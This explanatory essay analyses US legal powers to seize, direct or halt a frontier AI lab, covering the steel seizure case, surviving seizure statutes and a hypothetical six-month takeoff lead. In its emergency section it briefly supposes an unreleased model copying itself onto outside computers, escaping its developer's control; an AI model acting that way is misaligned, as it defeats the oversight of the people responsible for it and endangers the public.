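# US legal authorities for seizing or directing a frontier AI lab in an emergency

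## What would it mean to seize, direct or halt a frontier AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. All three are private businesses, but federal law gives the US government several ways to take a company's property or give it orders in an emergency. Most of the relevant statutes date from the Second World War, the Korean War or the Cold War, and Congress wrote them with steel, shipping, foreign trade and nuclear secrets in mind. How they would apply to an AI lab was largely speculative until 2026. That year the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, and two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and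 Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

People often use "nationalization" to describe seizing, directing or halting a lab. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the term into narrower questions: who has custody of a system, who decides on its release, who may use it and who has final authority. A formal takeover is the most extreme form. In the legally relevant sense, seizure means that the government takes possession of private property or takes over its management, temporarily or permanently. Under direction, the company keeps its property and its managers but must follow government orders. A halt is an order to stop, and it needs the least cooperation because the company doesn't have to build, deliver or explain anything.

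The distinctions between seizing, directing and halting a lab are not always clear. If officials copy a lab's model and leave the original in place, the lab keeps its files but loses exclusive control of its most valuable asset. Lawyers could argue at length over whether that is a seizure.

### What a lab's lead is made of

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Because weights are files, they are the easiest part of a lab's lead to hand over or steal. No later order can retrieve a copy that has reached a foreign server, but the government can try to keep the weights in the country beforehand. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 sanctions law, to stop a company from moving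 its weights, money and physical assets abroad.

The training code is just as easy to copy, but the methods behind it give an advantage only while competitors lack them. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out, Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked showing other developers how to go faster. A government that collected those methods would also have to keep them secret, and more people would know them.

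Computing power is physical, so nobody can copy it, and much of it does not belong to the lab, which often rents it from cloud companies. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, puts these commitments at billions or tens of billions of dollars. An order addressed to the lab does not by itself bind the company that owns the data center, so officials who wanted the chips would probably need a separate order for that company. jhallard estimates that reassigning existing machines takes weeks, while new chip orders take months or years.

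A frontier lab also depends on the people who know how its parts fit together. Much of what they know is unwritten skill and judgment, which the government cannot copy. The government can also do little to keep them at the lab, because California does not enforce most non-compete agreements and researchers can move between labs at will. Officials have some indirect leverage over staff who hold visas or would need a security clearance, but using it can drive people out as easily as keep them.

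### How a lead can feed on itself

A takeoff lead is an advantage that grows quickly because a lab's AI systems speed up its own AI research. An ordinary lead tends to shrink as competitors copy what works, but a takeoff lead can widen because a better model helps the lab finish the next one sooner, and the next one helps more. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In November METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration but called that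 figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. At the 1.9 ratio, a rival that started level and kept to the old pace would be six months behind in less than seven months. Real rivals have AI systems of their own, and METR studied only one company, so this calculation illustrates how a lead can widen but does not measure any lab's actual lead.

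A government might well want control of a frontier AI lab. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers, and he expects them to absorb frontier AI too.

### One lab and six demands

Suppose an American lab's automated research has put it six months ahead of every competitor. The lab is a private company with some foreign shareholders and employees, and it rents computing power from two cloud companies. It sells its released models to businesses and federal agencies but keeps its best model for its own research. It treats its methods as trade secrets and has never applied for a patent on them. Nobody accuses it of a crime. The president has decided that its lead is a matter of national security, and officials could make six demands.

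| Demand | What officials tell the hypothetical lab | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the weights | Deliver a full copy of the unreleased model to a government data center. | Seizure, or close to it |
| Serve the government first | Run the Pentagon's cyber work on the model before any other customer's. | Direction |
| Change the product or the research | Retrain the model so that it stops refusing military targeting requests. | Direction |
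| Halt training or release | Stop the current training run and keep the finished model off the market. | Halt |
| Keep the work secret | Publish nothing about the automated research and keep foreign employees away from it. | Direction |
| Give up management of the company | Replace the chief executive with someone the president has chosen. | Seizure |

One of these demands can lead to another, as when a demand for a copy of a model becomes a demand for new research. In a thought experiment by jhallard, the Pentagon obtains a lab's latest model and finds that it refuses certain work because training has built the refusals into its weights. The Pentagon then asks for a retrained version. The lab replies that no such product exists and that officials cannot specify it in technical terms, since nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence depends on the training that shapes its conduct.

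A halt order that only forbids releasing models would not stop a lab from extending a takeoff lead, because the lab could keep training and using models internally. The Indian Express reported that the models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased. To stop the lead from growing, officials would have to forbid further training, and possibly the lab's own use of its existing models.

### What the weights are worth without the lab

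The practical case against seizure is that officials could take everything on a lab's inventory and still not gain its lead. jhallard, arguing from the inside, says that there is no settled recipe for a frontier model and that a lab's success depends on judgment under time pressure and a fair amount of luck. On this account, a copied model stops being the best closed model available within a quarter. To keep up, the government would need the people who make the next one, and it can install a new chief executive more easily than it can make a researcher stay and work hard. Senior people would leave, investors would price in the political risk, and money for computing power would be harder to raise, so the government would end up controlling a company that had fallen behind.

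That scenario was invented by one former insider, and the main real-world evidence for it is weak. Meta hired leading researchers from competitors with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but when the essay appeared, it had not regained a place among the top labs. This suggests that hiring researchers individually is not enough to create a working team. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a government takes over a team that already works.

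How much the tacit-knowledge objection matters also depends on what officials want. It is serious if they want to stay ahead for years. If they want to use today's model for the six months before a competitor matches it, a copy of the model and enough chips may be enough. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a cyber-defense project. Even a temporary monopoly on that ability could be very useful to a military. If officials only want to halt the lab's work, tacit knowledge is no obstacle.

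The counterargument also holds that if AI does the research, whoever takes the weights takes much of the lab's ability to do research. jhallard concedes that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks much more like an ordinary defense contractor, which Washington has long experience managing. A small pilot on one task offers some support. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and asked them to make a piece of training software run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. Because assignment was random, the advantage can be attributed to the model and would presumably carry over to a copy of it.

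Anthropic describes a more ambitious trial from April 2026 that had its agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored them on how much of the gap between a poor baseline and the ideal result they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of computing power. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. METR's November assessment similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, as CNA reported.

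In late 2026, a government that took the weights but lost the staff would therefore probably get a powerful tool that would soon be outdated. The hypothetical lab is a harder case because its lead comes from automated research. A government that took both its weights and its computing power could keep much of that lead, though it is unclear how many of the people who choose the research problems it would also need to keep.

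### Where an order gets its force

Federal officials have no general power to command a company, so each order needs a legal basis in a statute or the Constitution. A statute may give the power to an agency, or to the president, who then delegates it to an agency. An agency acting on delegated power can do no more than the statute allowed the president to do. The president may also claim to act on powers the Constitution confers, such as those of commander in chief.

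*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) traces one such chain of authority to AI companies. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and a 2012 executive order delegated that power to the Commerce Department. In October 2023 President Biden told Commerce to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. By the end of January 2024 the department said it was doing so, but it had published no rule by that July. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A company that objects to such a demand can challenge whether the statute covers it, whether the president delegated the power, or whether the agency followed the legally required procedure.

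The same survey's short answer is that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. An emergency order to a single lab needs much less authority, so the survey does not settle whether existing law would support any of the six demands.

An executive order instructs the executive branch. It usually affects a private company only when an agency follows it with something addressed to the company, such as a regulation, subpoena, letter or contract term. Some government documents only make requests. An order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 invites developers to submit their strongest models for review up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). A request can be hard to distinguish from a command. By October, *The Many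 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's unpublished AI framework as a de facto licensing system.

The risk a lab takes by refusing a government request or order depends on its legal basis. Declining a voluntary request breaks no law. Defying an order under a statute can bring fines and, where the statute makes willful violation a crime, prosecution of the company or its officers. If a company ignores a subpoena, the agency normally asks a federal judge to enforce it, and disobeying the judge is contempt of court. A lab that thinks an order is unlawful can sue immediately and ask a judge to suspend it, or it can refuse to comply and challenge the order in its defense. Refusing is riskier because the lab faces the penalties if it loses. Officials can also retaliate through contracts, permits, visas and investigations, and a lab with huge computing bills may give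 in before any court has ruled. A lab has the strongest case for refusing when no statute fits the demand, because officials can then rely only on the president's own constitutional powers.

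## Can a president take over a company without a law that allows it?

The leading case on the limits of a president's own constitutional powers is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman had his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, six of the nine Supreme Court Justices ruled that Truman had no power to do so, even though steel was essential to supplying American troops in combat and the companies offered no evidence that he had exaggerated the danger. But the six Justices gave different reasons, and those differences leave some room for a president to act in a sudden catastrophe.

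### How the government took over the mills

The dispute began in late 1951, when the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on new contracts. On December 18 the union gave notice that it would strike at the end of the month. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union postponed the strike while the Board worked. In March 1952 the Board proposed a settlement, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

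Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that a stoppage would immediately cut the production of weapons and ammunition. Military production was using 84% of the national output of certain alloy steels. Truman could have avoided the strike by letting the companies raise prices a lot, but he told Congress that this would have wrecked the program to hold down inflation. He said in a speech that he would not be living up to his oath of office if he failed to keep the troops supplied (Truman Library, 1952).

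The Truman Library's text of *Executive Order 10340* (1952) is timed 9:50 p.m. on April 8, about two hours before the strike was due, and lists more than 80 companies. Sawyer took legal possession of the mills but told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, under his regulations. They went on collecting and paying money in their companies' names, and they could pay dividends and interest unless he decided otherwise. Sawyer gained the final say, including the power to set wages and working conditions, which the two sides were fighting about. Truman set no end date, and Sawyer was to return the mills when he judged that the government no longer needed them.

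The government could seize a frontier lab in the same way, keeping the chief executive and the researchers in their jobs under a federal official. That would avoid some of the damage of losing people who know how the lab works, but only if they were willing to stay. The steelworkers had already accepted the Board's proposed settlement, and AI researchers might be less cooperative.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In court the next day, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge based the seizure on the president's inherent executive powers and not on any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Inherent powers supposedly come with the office, without a specific grant. Judge Pine rejected the argument and on April 30 ordered Sawyer to end the seizure. The appeals court suspended his order the same day, so the government kept the mills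 until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, 55 days after Truman acted. In that time officials could copy a lab's weights many times over, and a judge who later ordered everything returned could not be sure of recovering every copy.

The government also argued that the companies should wait and seek compensation afterwards. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because earlier cases cast doubt on whether an owner could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure and because the damage to a running business would be hard to measure. A lab could likewise argue that the damage from seizing its weights would be hard to measure, since nobody knows how to price the loss of exclusive control over an unreleased model.

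### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, started from the premise that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed seizure, so only the Constitution could justify the order. Black held that a commander's authority in a theater of war did not extend to a labor dispute at home. The president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed didn't help Truman either, because that duty applies to laws somebody else has made. Truman had announced his own policy and told an official to write rules for carrying it out, which Black considered lawmaking. The president could not order the seizure alone, though Congress could have authorized it.

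Justice William Douglas agreed and added that the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, even for a week. Since only Congress can raise the revenue to pay that compensation, he concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure or ratify one afterwards. The owners of a frontier lab could claim an enormous sum, so needing Congress to fund the compensation is a practical obstacle as well as a constitutional one.

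The other members of the majority relied more on what Congress had already done. Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorized the seizure of factories, transport or communications, each time with limits such as a fixed period or a defined emergency. In 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes, Congress considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in an emergency. The House voted down one such amendment by more than three to one. Frankfurter thought this rejection was equivalent to a written prohibition.

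Frankfurter also rejected the claim that earlier presidents had established the power by using it. A long, unbroken practice that Congress knows about can help define what a president may do, and he cited one in which presidents had temporarily withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years. He found only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all between June and December 1941.

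Truman's lawyers were in an awkward position because he had statutory procedures available. Under Taft-Hartley, he could have appointed a board of inquiry, asked a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days, and then reported to Congress. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him order defense goods from a plant and seize the plant if it failed to deliver. Under the Defense Production Act, he could have used condemnation, the formal process for a compulsory purchase, but the government dismissed this process as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

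Justice Tom Clark objected that the government had never explained why it could not have placed orders under the Selective Service Act. During the First World War, officials had seized at least one factory on the same day they served it with a compulsory order. Clark believed that the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave emergency, but that the president has to follow any procedure Congress has prescribed for that kind of emergency. He cited *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a ship that the navy had captured on its way from a French port. Congress had authorized the capture of ships sailing to French ports, and the Court held that the president could not extend this to ships sailing from French ports.

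Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He saw no statute that prohibited the seizure. He argued that Congress had ordered a military buildup and a program against inflation, that a steel shutdown would have ruined both, and that Truman had acted to keep them going until Congress could decide. Vinson compared this to a judge's temporary order that preserves a situation while a case is pending. Truman had reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and again on April 21, when he acknowledged that it could reject what he had done. The Wage Stabilization Board had already delayed the strike for 99 days, longer than the 80 days a Taft-Hartley injunction would have.

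Vinson saw the president as a caretaker for Congress's programs. But Congress had chosen how to protect those programs and had left out general seizure. If a president can skip the conditions in a seizure law whenever they are inconvenient, it is hard to see why Congress would write them. The majority also did not treat Congress's failure to respond to Truman's messages as approval. A president who took over a lab and then informed Congress would still need Congress to pass a law authorizing the takeover.

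### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson wrote the opinion that lawyers now cite most. As Attorney General in 1941, he had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of a strike-bound aircraft plant in California, and Truman's side quoted that defense back to him. Jackson replied that his earlier advocacy should not bind him as a judge. He also considered the facts different because the aircraft company had binding defense contracts, the plant held government property, and the owners had all but consented.

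He proposed that presidential power has no fixed size. It grows or shrinks depending on what Congress has done about the same subject.

| What Congress has done | What the president can rely on | Did it fit the steel seizure? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | His own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. His power is at its strongest. | No. The government admitted that no statute authorized it. |
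| Neither granted nor denied the power | His own powers only, in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend on events | No. Congress had already passed laws on seizing private property. |
| Opposed the action, expressly or by implication | His own powers minus those of Congress. His power is at its weakest. | Yes. |

Jackson joined the majority's opinion but wrote this part for himself alone. Later Courts adopted it. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), on the settlement of claims against Iran, the Justices treated the categories as points on a spectrum. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), on military commissions for detainees at Guantánamo Bay, the Court cited Jackson for the rule that a president may not disregard limits Congress has set under its own war powers. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court called his scheme the accepted framework. It ruled that President George W. Bush could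 not order state courts to obey an international judgment, because the treaties behind it gave him no such authority and implied that he lacked it.

A president can act against the will of Congress only where the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court struck down a law requiring the State Department to record Israel as the birthplace in the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem if they asked, because only the president can recognize foreign governments. The same argument would probably fail for the takeover of a domestic company, because all six Justices in the majority in the steel seizure case accepted that Congress can legislate on such takeovers.

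In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended on what the statute authorized, and the Court had little occasion to change Jackson's test.

The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling may make it harder for a president to reach Jackson's strongest category, in which he acts with Congress's authorization. Three Justices saw no emergency exception to the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to claim powers of vast economic or political importance. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reported that Chief Justice Roberts also suggested courts should be skeptical when a president uses an alleged emergency to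 take over Congress's powers. Three votes are not a majority, but a president who claimed that vague statutory language let him seize an AI company could expect those Justices to ask for clearer authorization.

### Where a frontier lab would fit

Congress has passed no law specifically on taking over AI companies. A president's lawyers would argue that this silence puts the order in Jackson's twilight zone, where the urgency of a situation can matter a great deal. The lab's lawyers would answer that the relevant subject is the seizure of private companies, which Congress has legislated on repeatedly.

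The result could depend on which description a court accepts, and Jackson's approach favors the lab. He considered laws on the seizure of private property in general, not just laws about steel. He found that Congress had covered the subject with several statutes and concluded that Truman could not claim to be filling a gap. On that reasoning, a president who took the hypothetical lab's weights or installed a new chief executive without meeting the conditions of any seizure statute would be in much the same position as Truman. The main uncertainty is how many of those statutes remain in force. Where Congress has let one expire, the lab would argue that Congress withdrew the power, while the government would argue that Congress only stopped regulating the subject.

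The demand that the Pentagon's work come first has better prospects. If the Defense Production Act covers the order, the president acts with Congress's authorization. A court would then presume in his favor, and Jackson wrote that a challenger would carry a heavy burden of persuasion. Much of the argument over a lab would therefore concern the wording of old statutes, because an order that would be close to unassailable under a statute can be very weak if the statute doesn't quite cover it.

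An order to stop training is harder to classify. It seizes nothing, so the laws on seizure do not directly address it. If no export, sanctions or supply law applies to a training run inside the United States, a court could reasonably find that Congress has been silent. Black's reasoning would still count against the president. He objected to Truman's making a policy for private companies and having officials enforce it, and that objection applies as much to an order to halt research, redirect it or keep it secret as it does to a seizure. The twilight zone may therefore give the president less power over private companies at home than the name suggests.

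The lab would have more trouble using Frankfurter's argument, which relied on Congress having debated and voted down a specific seizure power in 1947. The lab would struggle to find an equally clear vote on AI. A bill that died in committee is much weaker evidence that Congress opposed a power, because members let bills die for many reasons. Frankfurter distinguished between a problem that Congress had specifically addressed and one where judges have to guess what it would have wanted.

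Existing government contracts could help the president somewhat. Jackson thought the aircraft plant was different from the steel mills partly because the plant's owner already owed the government defense goods. A lab that sells models to federal agencies looks more like the aircraft company than the steel mills did, at least for the models it has agreed to supply. But the hypothetical lab has not agreed to supply the unreleased model that officials most want.

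### An imminent attack or a model out of control

The case for acting without a statute is strongest when the harm would occur before Congress could vote. Suppose the lab's unreleased model is copying itself onto outside computers, or foreign agents are hours away from stealing it, and the managers refuse to disconnect the data center. The president then sends federal officers to cut the power.

The opinions in the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, leave more room for a takeover without a statute than the ruling against Truman suggests. Only Black and Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure, according to Fisher. Justice Harold Burton, who voted with the majority, wrote that the situation was not comparable to an imminent invasion or threatened attack and that he was not deciding what a president could do in one. Clark believed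 the president had emergency power where Congress had prescribed no procedure, and the three dissenters would have gone further. Frankfurter did not decide whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Jackson would have given a president the widest latitude in using force against the outside world.

An older precedent, which Vinson relied on, is *United States v. Russell* (1872), a case about three river steamers that army quartermasters took during the Civil War. The Court accepted that officers may take private property in cases of extreme necessity, during war or "immediate and impending public danger", if they can prove the emergency and the government pays. A self-copying model might qualify as an impending public danger, although the Justices had military emergencies in mind.

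However, Truman's lawyers also argued that an emergency justified the seizure, and they lost, even though the country was at war and they had sworn statements from the officials in charge of defense and atomic energy. Clark read *Russell* narrowly, as a case about military necessity in an area of combat. Jackson noted that the framers knew about emergencies but made almost no express provision for them beyond the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. He suspected they had feared that emergency powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Weimar Germany, whose constitution let the president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. Governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years, before Hitler had the rights suspended permanently.

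Jackson's alternative was for Congress to pass emergency laws in advance that lie dormant until a president needs them. By 1939 there were 99 such grants of power. This is a good answer to the emergency argument when Congress has foreseen the type of crisis, as it had with strikes. Frankfurter assumed that industrial shutdowns give enough warning for Congress to begin legislating. An AI system that escapes its developer's control might give very little warning. If Congress has never legislated for such an event, the president would not be ignoring a procedure it had prescribed. At least on Clark's reasoning, that would put the president in a considerably stronger position than Truman was.

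But the facts would be harder to establish. Everyone in 1952 could see that a strike was coming and knew what steel was used for. The few engineers with access to a model may disagree about whether it is out of control, and some of the evidence may be secret. Vinson assumed, without deciding, that judges may examine a president's finding that an emergency exists. A judge who did so here would depend heavily on testimony from the lab and from the officials who want to control it.

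The emergency argument depends mostly on the lack of time, so it weakens as time passes. It could plausibly support cutting the power to a data center for a night, or holding the site for a few days while Congress meets. It supports much less once the model is contained, and it would not obviously let officials keep a copy of the weights for the Pentagon. If a lab has done nothing more than gain a six-month lead, officials can watch that lead develop, and it may threaten national security without threatening an immediate attack. Truman faced a more immediate danger, with about two hours left before the steel strike, and six Justices still ruled that he needed a law.

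## Which laws still allow outright seizure, and at what price?

Presidents once had far more seizure powers than they have now. In 1973 a Senate committee counted 470 legal provisions that old emergency proclamations kept active, and *Senate Report 93-549* listed seizing property and controlling production among the powers they granted. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on those proclamations. Three of the remaining statutes matter most for a frontier AI lab. Two let the government take a plant whose owner does not fill a military order, and the third lets it take over communications equipment.

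| Law | Trigger | What officials may take | Criminal penalty | Last known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816, from the Selective Service Act of 1948 | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for military articles or materials. No war is needed. | Any plant, mine or other facility of that company | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both | No well-known seizure under the 1948 text. Its 1940 predecessor supported seizures in the Second World War. |
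| 10 U.S.C. 4882, formerly 2538 | A company refuses a government order in time of war or when war is imminent. | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or necessary military supplies | Up to three years in prison and a fine | No well-known seizure under the current text. Its ancestor dates from 1916. |
| 47 U.S.C. 606, section 706 of the Communications Act | The president proclaims a war or threat of war. For radio, another national emergency is enough. | Radio stations, wire communication facilities and their equipment | Usually up to one year in prison and $1,000, or $5,000 for a company | Second World War |

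Some narrower seizure powers also survive. The U.S. Code's *Procurement of Ships and Material During War* allows the seizure of factories that refuse Navy orders for ships or war material. Another section lets the president take over federally licensed power projects for purposes involving the country's safety. That could give officials control of some of a data center's electricity, but not of the lab.

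### When a company does not fill a military order

The Selective Service provision is the most useful of the three in peacetime. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* lets an agency order an article or material from anyone who operates a facility that can produce it, and the company must give the order whatever priority the president prescribes. The president must first find that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and Congress must already have authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission. The two sides negotiate a price, but if they disagree, the company must still deliver and accept a price set later.

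If the company "refuses or fails" to do any of this, the president may take immediate possession of its facilities and have an agency run them. The word "fails" could cover a lab that tries to comply. Suppose officials order a version of the model that accepts military targeting requests, and the lab tries to retrain it but cannot reach the required quality. The managers would have committed no crime, because the penalty applies only to willful conduct, but the president could still claim the right to take possession.

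This law also addresses new products more directly than the Defense Production Act does. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, found it unclear whether the Defense Production Act can make a company supply something it does not already make. Under section 3816, a facility counts as capable of producing an article if the president determines that it can be "readily converted" to producing it. The lab could still argue that its facility can't be "readily converted" because nobody knows how to remove the refusals reliably.

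If an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the government must notify the House and Senate Armed Services Committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session. Breaks of more than three days do not count, so the wait can last well over two months, a large part of a six-month lead. As written, the law also lets either house block the order by resolution during that period. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house cannot veto executive action on its own. The blocking power is therefore probably void, and it is unsettled whether the notice and waiting period would remain in force without it.

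Officials could try to avoid the wait by placing a small order. The text does not limit a seizure to facilities worth about as much as the order, so a lab that refused a $10 million order could in principle lose possession of a data center worth billions. But a full copy of an unreleased frontier model is worth more than $25 million, and a court might not accept an artificially low price for it.

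The wartime provision, *Industrial mobilization* in the U.S. Code, has no waiting period and was still in force in September 2026. Any department may order "necessary products or materials" from a company that makes them or could make them, and the president may seize the plant if the owner or operator refuses. Notes in the U.S. Code trace the power to the National Defense Act of 1916. The takeover of Smith & Wesson's revolver factory on September 13, 1918 may have been one use of it. A post on a collectors' forum, *S&W 1917 vs. Colt 1917*, gives that date and reports little effect on production, but it does not identify the legal basis. Production at a factory making a settled revolver design is also a poor guide to how a research lab would perform under new managers.

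In 2026 the government could at least argue that the country was at war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and the conflict was still limiting energy shipments in October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The statute does not say whether Congress must have declared war, and military courts have read "time of war" both ways in other laws. They applied it to the undeclared war in Korea in *United States v. Bancroft* (1953), but required a declaration in *United States v. Averette* (1970), which concerned the court-martial of a civilian in Vietnam. A lab would rely on *Averette*, since it would also be asking a court to limit military power over civilians.

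### Closing the wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president act without a company first refusing an order. Once he has proclaimed a war or a threat of war, he can close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment, or put the facility under a government department's control. This power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner. For radio, a proclaimed disaster or other national emergency is also enough.

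Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations. Congress extended the president's power to wire communications in January 1942. Truman revoked the wartime orders in 1947.

The Communications Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable. Officials could therefore make a good case that the Act lets them cut a data center's outside connections, which would stop customers from reaching a model or make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Their authority to shut down the processors is less clear. Machines in a training run constantly exchange data over cables, but they do so to compute, and most people would not call the building a communications facility. A lab with its own cluster could therefore keep training after officials disconnected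 it from the internet.

### The seizure power that lapsed

None of these laws is as direct as Title II of the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, which Congress let expire on June 30, 1953 (Levin, 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*). Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies, component parts, and the materials or facilities needed to make or operate them, even if the company had not refused an order. The president had to determine that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that he had exhausted all other means of getting the property on fair terms. Congress added a power to condemn property in 1951.

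Under Title II, officials could have argued that the weights were a component of a military system and taken them directly. Now that Title II has lapsed, they have to fit the demand into an order for articles or materials and wait for the lab to refuse or fail. The lapse might also change how courts read the rest of the Defense Production Act. The 1950 act put the power to allocate materials and facilities in one title and the power to take them in another. If allocation already included taking property, Title II would have been largely unnecessary. A lab could reasonably argue that Congress kept the power to allocate but gave up the power to take.

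The government could argue that the expiry of a wartime measure is weaker evidence that Congress opposed seizure than the 1947 vote cited in the steel case. But a president relying on the Defense Production Act would still have to find the seizure power in the provisions that remain in force.

### Is a data center a plant, and are weights an article?

A data center easily fits the words "other facility" in section 3816. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, so the lab would argue that Congress meant places like plants and mines. But training a model has a lot in common with heavy industry. jhallard describes labs as taking in large amounts of data and using energy-intensive processes to turn it into models that other businesses depend on, and sees a real similarity to steel mills. The word "plant" in the wartime provision is harder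 for the government to apply to a lab because it refers to plants that "manufacture" arms or supplies.

Ownership may be a bigger problem. Section 3816 allows possession of a facility "of such person", meaning the company that failed to fill the order. If the hypothetical lab refuses an order, the government gets no obvious right to seize the data centers the lab rents from cloud companies. Officials could send orders to the cloud companies too, but the president would have no ground for seizing the data centers of any that complied.

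It is most doubtful whether the 1948 statute covers the weights. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things, not digital files sent from abroad, and a court could read the 1948 statute the same way. The government would point to *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), in which the Supreme Court treated software as a component of a computer only once it existed as a physical copy. Officials could therefore order storage drives with the weights on them. The drives would be articles, though the lab would object that it doesn't sell drives and that the government wants only the information.

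It is even harder for the government to use this law to order access to a model over the internet, because such access is a service and section 3816 covers only articles and materials. The government could have the model delivered and run it on its own machines, but it would then need staff who knew how to operate it.

### How a contested takeover ran

The Second World War seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company in Chicago, shows how much can depend on this kind of wording. The federal government made more than fifty domestic property seizures under wartime statutes, according to EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court*, and this was one of the most bitterly contested. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, had obeyed a War Labor Board order under protest after Roosevelt intervened. A year later he refused to renew the union's contract or recognize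 the union at the Chicago warehouse.

On the evening of April 26, 1944, 30 soldiers entered Montgomery Ward's headquarters with rifles and an executive order, according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952: Truman seizes steel mills*. Roosevelt had told the Commerce Secretary to run the business. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, would not leave, and two soldiers carried him out of his office while he shouted "To hell with the government!", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The government gave the company back after two weeks. It seized it again that December and held it until the war ended, according to Sharing History's *Smith-Connally and Montgomery Ward*.

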